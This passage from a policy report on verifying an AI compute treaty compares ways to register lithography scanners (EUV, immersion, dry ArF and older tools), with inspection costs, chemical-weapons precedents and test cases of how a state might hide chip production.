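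Customs and banking records can also help. Wasil and colleagues describe Blue Lantern, a US programme that checks buyers of American defence equipment before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. A registry could do the same for new scanners. At recent rates, it would cover roughly 190 EUV and immersion machines a year, and inspectors could do most of these checks during visits they would be making anyway.

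A secret fab would employ many people who might talk. Wasil and colleagues suggest protecting and paying informants, as the US financial regulator does. The regulator gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues also propose regular interviews with employees, because a government could otherwise stop its workers from contacting inspectors.

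When evidence points to a particular building, inspectors need the right to enter it quickly. The IAEA's version of this right, complementary access, normally gives inspectors entry within 24 hours, and sometimes with as little as two hours' notice, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. The IAEA used it 183 times in 2018, for about 6% of its verifications. At the same rate, a registry of EUV and immersion scanners would need about 16 visits a year, or about 75 inspector-days. Short notice should work better for scanners than for papers or small samples, because nobody can dismantle an immersion scanner and clean up the room overnight.

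### Clerical errors and false alarms

A large registry would produce many false alarms. A clerk might mistype a serial number, or a company might move a stepper to another building and forget to report it. Sellers and buyers would sometimes both declare the same machine, or neither would. Owners also strip old machines for parts, so the registry would need a rule for when a partly stripped machine stops counting as a scanner.

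If 1% of entries are wrong in any year, there would be about three errors for EUV tools, 17 for immersion tools and 90 for the older classes. If each error takes a visit of five inspector-days to resolve, that adds 15, 85 and 450 inspector-days respectively. Inspectors could settle many cases with a photograph or a phone call, so these figures are probably high for a 1% error rate.

But the older classes would probably have a higher error rate, because their machines have changed hands more often and some of the paperwork is lost. At a 5% error rate, they would produce 450 errors a year and up to 2,250 days of work, nearly twice as much as all routine inspections of EUV and immersion scanners.

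False alarms also make real violations harder to recognise. If each group contained one real violation and its 1% of innocent errors, a discrepancy among EUV tools would have a 25% chance of being the violation, compared with 6% for immersion tools and 1% for the older classes. Inspectors who had just found innocent explanations for 90 missing steppers would probably expect one for the next too.

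Some errors would turn into diplomatic disputes. The allegation that a single EUV scanner had reached China occupied a US cabinet member, ASML and the Dutch parliament for weeks. Rival governments could make similar accusations over any missing machine, and a list with hundreds of errors would give them many chances to do so. A treaty could limit this by giving owners about a month to correct small mistakes privately. For EUV and immersion scanners, inspectors should investigate during that month.

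### The burden on firms with no part in AI

Chemical companies already work under a comparable system. Every party to the Chemical Weapons Convention must submit declarations each year, as set out in OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). The UK government collects the information from companies, universities and public bodies. It must report past activities within 90 days of the end of the year, according to its *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Forecasts for the next year are due 60 to 90 days before it begins, depending on the chemicals.

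If a lithography registry followed Scher and colleagues' draft and required updates every 90 days, sites would report less information but more often. Suppose each update takes one working day, and preparing for and hosting an inspection takes three. A site with two inspections a year would then spend ten working days a year on the registry. Across the 400 sites with only older tools, that comes to 4,000 working days a year, or about €2 million at €500 a day.

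The paperwork would therefore cost industry far less than the inspections would cost governments. A large carmaker's chip supplier would hardly notice it, but it would burden a university laboratory with two old steppers and a few technicians, especially if the laboratory also had to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval before selling a machine. With 350 to 550 older machines resold each year, that requirement would delay many ordinary sales.

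Firms could also reasonably object to being listed. A maker of pressure sensors would have to show its production line to foreign inspectors because its machines could, in principle, print some undemanding layers of an AI chip. The firm would gain nothing from the inspection, and the treaty almost never would either. Complaints from hundreds of such firms could weaken support for the treaty in national parliaments, which would be a greater loss than €2 million.

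Exempting small sites would avoid many of these complaints. The chemical treaty has such an exemption for ordinary organic chemicals. Plants have to declare them only if they made more than 200 tonnes in the previous year, or more than 30 tonnes for certain compounds containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. States can be stricter about more dangerous substances. Britain has no minimum quantity for national totals in two such groups, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025).

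If 1,000 older machines are in two-machine workshops, exempting those workshops would leave out a ninth of the older machines but cut inspection work at sites with only older tools by more than half. The same exemption would be a mistake for immersion scanners, because two of them could print the critical layers for tens of thousands of H100-equivalents a year.

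## Comparing narrow, broad and tiered coverage

Most of a registry's cost comes from travelling to sites, so the price of adding one class depends on which others are already listed. Drafters therefore have to compare whole lists, and five are worth considering:

1. EUV only, with 314 working scanners at about 20 sites.
2. EUV and immersion, with about 2,000 scanners at 130 sites.
3. Those two classes plus dry ArF, with about 2,600 scanners at 170 sites.
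4. Every class, with about 11,000 machines at 530 sites.
5. Tiers, with lighter duties for less important machines.

The third list is based on an assumed total of 600 dry ArF scanners, with 400 in fabs that also have immersion scanners and the other 200 spread over 40 other fabs. In every scheme, owners of individually listed scanners would log each exposure and the mask used for it.

### A design for three tiers

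| | First tier | Second tier | Third tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | EUV scanners, including prototypes; nanoimprint machines | Immersion scanners; dry ArF scanners delivered after the treaty takes effect | Older dry ArF, all KrF and i-line scanners; electron-beam mask writers |
| Owner's records | An entry for each machine and its main modules, with exposure and mask logs | An entry for each machine, with exposure and mask logs | One total per class for each site |
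| Updates | Within a week of any change | Every 90 days | Once a year |
| Moves | 14 days' notice and approval | 14 days' notice and approval | No notice |
| Inspections | Four visits a year, with every machine checked each time | Two visits a year, with a random third of machines checked each time | One visit a year to a random tenth of sites |
| Makers' reports | Deliveries, upgrades, servicing and scrapping | The same | Sales, with serial number and buyer |

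Sites with only one or two third-tier machines would report nothing, but the makers would still report any new machines those sites bought. Inspectors would visit a tenth of the third-tier sites each year, which is 40 visits, mainly to look for undeclared immersion scanners rather than to correct the totals.

The design covers masks through the logs. Mask writers are in the third tier because regular visits to mask shops would add many sites for little benefit. Packaging steppers would appear only in makers' sales reports. Packaging plants and HBM belong under the treaty's rules for tracking chips.

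### The chemical schedules

The closest precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. It covers many commercial plants as well as military ones because many toxic chemicals and their ingredients also have peaceful uses (Tucker, *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban*).

OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers toxic chemicals that states developed or used mainly as weapons and that have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals can help make weapons but have some legitimate uses, and industry does not produce them in large quantities. Schedule 3 chemicals can also help make weapons, but industry produces them in large quantities for significant legitimate uses. Plants that make other organic chemicals form a fourth group, with the lightest duties.

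The main rules are in the treaty text published by the OPCW:

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | Other organic chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly amount above which a site must declare | 100 g for research or medicine | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes for some compounds |
| Yearly amount above which inspectors may visit | The same | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
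| How inspectors choose sites | Systematic checks, according to risk | By risk, after a first visit to each site | Weighted random draw | Weighted random draw |
| Minimum notice | – | 48 hours | 120 hours | 120 hours |
| Longest visit without an agreed extension | Depends on risk | 96 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |

A state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and both sides normally have to give 30 days' notice of a transfer. The convention also limits inspections in the two lightest groups. A state with n such sites can receive at most

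min (3 + 0.05 × n, 20)

inspections a year across both groups. A state with 100 sites therefore receives at most eight. A registry could adopt a similar cap for its third tier, so that no country felt singled out, but a cap on immersion scanners would be dangerous.

### What happened to the lightly treated plants

The group with the lightest rules now takes up most of the inspectors' effort. The OPCW (2025) gives these figures for 2024:

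| | Sites declared | Sites open to inspection | Inspections | Share of open sites visited | Inspector-days per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 3% | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 8 |

The fourth group accounted for 137 of the 200 industry inspections and just over half the inspector-days. At that rate, inspectors would still need 32 years to visit every site once.

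Eight inspector-days for a light visit is also more than the five and a half the registry model allows for a third-tier site. At the chemical rate, the 40 third-tier visits would take about 330 inspector-days a year instead of 220.

The OPCW eventually had to create tiers within the lightest group. The OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology for the Selection* (2011) describes a score based on factors such as a site's output, its products and how recently inspectors had visited. The organisation ranks each state's uninspected sites by this score, divides them into thirds, and draws 85% of first inspections from the top third, 10% from the middle and 5% from the bottom. This method was meant to last until states agreed on a permanent one, but the OPCW (2023) still called it interim 12 years later.

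A registry could do the same from the start by weighting its 40 visits towards fabs that process 300 mm wafers, since immersion scanners are built for that size. A fab's recent purchase of advanced etching machines would be another reason to visit it.

Records are also much worse for the less dangerous chemicals. By the OPCW's count, both countries involved declared 28 of the 29 transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals in 2023. Of the 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the declaration threshold, 567 showed discrepancies. Wrong declarations also led to three inspections in 2024 at plants that were not subject to inspection.

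Third-tier scanner reports should be easier to reconcile than chemical transfers, because both sides can count whole machines and check serial numbers. But site totals would not show which machine was missing, so third-tier owners should keep a list of serial numbers on site even if they report only totals.

The convention's worst failure was in Syria, and it had little to do with the convention's tiers. Syria amended its first declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research facilities and six chemical warfare agents. The OPCW could never confirm that the Assad government's declaration was complete.

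Any member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another, and only a three-quarters majority of the executive council can block it. No state has ever requested one. All five registry schemes need some way to investigate undeclared machines, so drafters should let inspectors start such visits instead of waiting for one government to accuse another.

### Where machines differ from chemicals

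The convention can exempt small amounts because a few grams for medical research pose little military danger, but even a few immersion scanners are too many to exempt.

Schedule 1 chemicals are also easier to control than EUV scanners. They have almost no peaceful use, so the Chemical Weapons Convention can limit each state to one tonne and leave inspectors only 28 sites to check. EUV scanners make chips for phones and computers as well as for AI, and the registry would not limit how many scanners a state could own.

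Unlike chemicals, which get used up, a scanner can work for decades and change owners several times. A registry therefore has to track each machine until it is scrapped. This takes more work than recording yearly production but leaves a longer trail of evidence.

The comparison works best for visits to the groups with the lightest rules. At Schedule 3 plants and other chemical plants, inspectors aim in particular to confirm that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals. Inspectors at an old chip factory would likewise look for something more dangerous than the declared equipment. An immersion scanner is also harder to remove before a visit than a chemical.

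### Four test cases

Suppose a violator secretly removes one immersion scanner from each of seven declared memory fabs. An EUV-only registry would have no record of them. If inspectors visit each fab twice a year and check half the machines each time, one round of visits has a 1 − (1/2)⁷, or 99%, chance of revealing at least one missing scanner. In the tiered scheme they check a third, and the chance is 1 − (2/3)⁷, or 94%. A second, independent round raises it to over 99%.

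Checking fewer serial numbers saves only about 57 inspector-days a year. Reviewing a third of the immersion machines' logs instead of all of them saves much more, about 450 inspector-days, if a year of one machine's logs takes 0.4 inspector-days to review.

If the owner never declared the seven scanners, inspectors would have to learn of them from makers' delivery records or a tip, or come across the hidden line during a visit. If that line is in an old factory that declared only dry machines, inspectors would visit twice a year under the every-class scheme, while under the tiered scheme the factory would have a one in ten chance of a visit each year.

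The next case is an EUV scanner that its owner declares idle but keeps running. Every scheme would list this machine with the correct serial number and location. At typical speed it could print about 29,000 undeclared 3 nm wafers a year.

Inspectors could catch this with a seal on the opening where wafers enter, or with usage records that the owner cannot alter. They could also compare the declaration with the data ASML receives from working scanners. Those wafers would also need about two fifths of one immersion scanner's yearly capacity, so inspectors would have another clue under schemes that list immersion scanners. In a fab with 15 immersion scanners, however, that is less than 3% of total immersion capacity, and the owner could easily pass it off as rework.

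A mature fab converted to AI chips is harder to notice, because no scanner has to move. Hua Hong's reported move into 7 nm chips may be an example. The conversion would show up in the logs but not in a list of serial numbers. If a 28 nm wafer takes 20 immersion exposures and a 7 nm wafer takes 50, the fab's exposures per wafer would more than double, and its masks would show a different kind of chip. A third of the logs should be enough to detect the conversion if it involves most of the fab's lines.

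Finally, suppose a state prints 1.3 million AI processors at 28 nm, which together have as much computing power as 10,000 H100s. This would take about 10,000 wafers. An ordinary 28 nm fab would print the finest layers on immersion scanners, so the mask logs could reveal the chips. To avoid those logs, the state could print those layers in two passes on old dry ArF scanners. Even an every-class registry would then show only normal machines in their normal places, unless inspectors happened to examine the masks for these chips. The data centre would be easier to find, because it would draw about 140 megawatts.

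The table lists the evidence each scheme would give inspectors. Its last column gives inspector-days per year without and with log reviews, using the same assumptions about visits as before.

| Scheme | Hidden immersion line | EUV scanner falsely declared idle | Converted mature fab | Many 28 nm processors | Inspector-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV only | None | Usage records or a broken seal | None, unless it adds EUV | None | 191 / 317 |
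| EUV and immersion | Missing machines, almost certainly within six months | The same, plus extra immersion exposures | Exposure and mask logs | Mask logs, if the fab uses immersion | 1,241 / 2,047 |
| These plus dry ArF | The same | The same | The same | Mask logs, unless the fab uses only KrF and i-line | 1,621 / 2,667 |
| Every class | The same, plus regular visits to old factories | The same | The same | Mask logs at any fab | 5,341 / 9,747 |
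| Tiers | Missing machines, probably within six months | The same, with more frequent visits | A sample of the logs | Mask logs, if the fab uses immersion; sales reports, if it buys new dry scanners | 1,659 / 2,011 |

### Listing older tools by site

A site-based rule would list any older tool in the same building as a first- or second-tier machine. This would add about 3,000 machines but no new sites, and only about 300 inspector-days a year.

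The rule would make it harder to falsify logs. A thousand undeclared 7 nm wafers would normally require about 50,000 immersion exposures and 37,000 exposures on older machines, so an owner would have to alter both sets of records and keep them consistent. A violator could avoid this by printing every layer on immersion scanners, but would then have more immersion exposures to explain.

Tiered coverage would not help against a hidden line in an old factory, because only a declared EUV or immersion scanner triggers the rule and a violator would not declare one. Owners could also escape the rule by moving their KrF scanners to a building next door, so the treaty should treat all buildings that share a wafer-transport system as one.

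Some chemical sites also fall into more than one group. Under an OPCW rule for the two lightest groups, an inspection for one group also counts for the other, so inspectors select the site less often. The registry's inspectors should similarly check everything at a site in one visit. But a fab with immersion scanners should not get fewer visits because it also has older tools.

### What each boundary encourages

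Owners would have reason to buy the most capable machines that the registry leaves out. If it covered only EUV, those would be immersion scanners. If it also covered immersion, scanner makers would have reason to improve the overlay of dry ArF scanners, which could help a violator make 16 nm chips. If it covered dry ArF too, the best alternative would be KrF scanners, which are good enough for 28 nm chips but not for chips much more advanced than that. Each extension of the registry therefore reduces the advantage of evading it.

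Listing every class removes the boundary between listed and unlisted scanners, but small sites remain a problem. A state that knew inspectors rarely visited a workshop might register the two immersion scanners there as old steppers. In the tiered scheme, sales reports would show whether buyers were switching to unlisted machines, so the treaty's technical body could respond before many had switched.

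The right boundary also depends on how much computing power the treaty allows outside monitored sites. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the limits in existing proposals, including one by Anthony Aguirre and another by Andrea Miotti and colleagues. The table converts these limits into numbers of H100s, at 10¹⁵ operations a second each. It also shows how long one immersion scanner would take to print the critical layers of enough Huawei chips to reach each limit, and how much electrical power 28 nm chips would need to provide the same computing capacity.

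| Proposed limit | H100-equivalents | Time on one immersion scanner | Power on 28 nm chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre, prohibited above | 100,000 | 2.3 years | 1,400 MW |
| Miotti and colleagues, prohibited above | 10,000 | 12 weeks | 140 MW |
| Aguirre, regulated above | 1,000 | 8 days | 14 MW |
| Miotti and colleagues, regulated above | 100 | 20 hours | 1.4 MW |
| Scher and colleagues, monitored above | 16 | 3 hours | 0.2 MW |

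A few immersion scanners could make enough chips to reach even the highest of these limits, so a registry covering only EUV scanners would be enough only for a treaty with a much looser limit. Dry scanners start to matter when the limit falls to around 1,000 H100-equivalents, because a 28 nm data centre of that size is small enough for satellites to miss. At still lower limits, inspectors would depend more on mask logs and chip tracking than on any list of machines.

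Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the parties could change the training limits after the treaty took effect, and they could use the same procedure to move machines between tiers. A treaty might also set automatic rules in advance, for example that all dry ArF scanners join the second tier if the limit falls below 1,000 H100-equivalents. Such rules are worth having because formal changes can be very slow. According to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022), states first changed the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules in 2019, 22 years after the convention took effect.

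### The case for each scheme

Nuclear arms control offers the best argument for starting with EUV alone. Baker finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. International safeguards began with research reactors and later covered all nuclear facilities in a state. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. An EUV registry would similarly let governments practise at 20 sites before they opened their memory fabs. But it took the scare over Iraq to strengthen nuclear safeguards, so an EUV-only treaty should include a date for adding immersion scanners.

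Listing EUV and immersion scanners together is simple. The list would cover all the scanners that fabs are known to use for the critical layers of 7 nm chips, and an owner would have the same duties for each. Nobody would have to argue about tiers or keep revising a scoring method the way the OPCW has. The main weakness compared with tiers is that inspectors would have no routine reason to enter an old factory.

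Adding dry ArF scanners would take fairly little work, about 380 inspector-days a year, not counting log reviews. The registry would then cover every 193 nm scanner, which would remove the incentive to develop a very precise dry model and prepare the registry for a lower compute limit. For now, though, much of that work would go into checking scanners too imprecise for 16 nm chips, and the tiered scheme would already list new dry scanners.

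Listing every class would be affordable, and only this scheme includes frequent visits to old factories, where a violator might hide a production line. That benefit comes from the visits rather than the list of steppers, so a treaty could fund more random visits without requiring an entry for every machine.

Once log reviews are included, the tiered scheme would need about as many inspector-days as a scheme covering only EUV and immersion scanners. Sampling the immersion logs would save enough time for more frequent EUV checks and 40 visits to older factories. But drafters would have to accept more complicated rules and weaker evidence about individual immersion scanners. They would also have to protect funding for the upper tiers, because a third tier that grew to thousands of sites could take over the inspection budget, as the most lightly regulated group of chemical plants has done.
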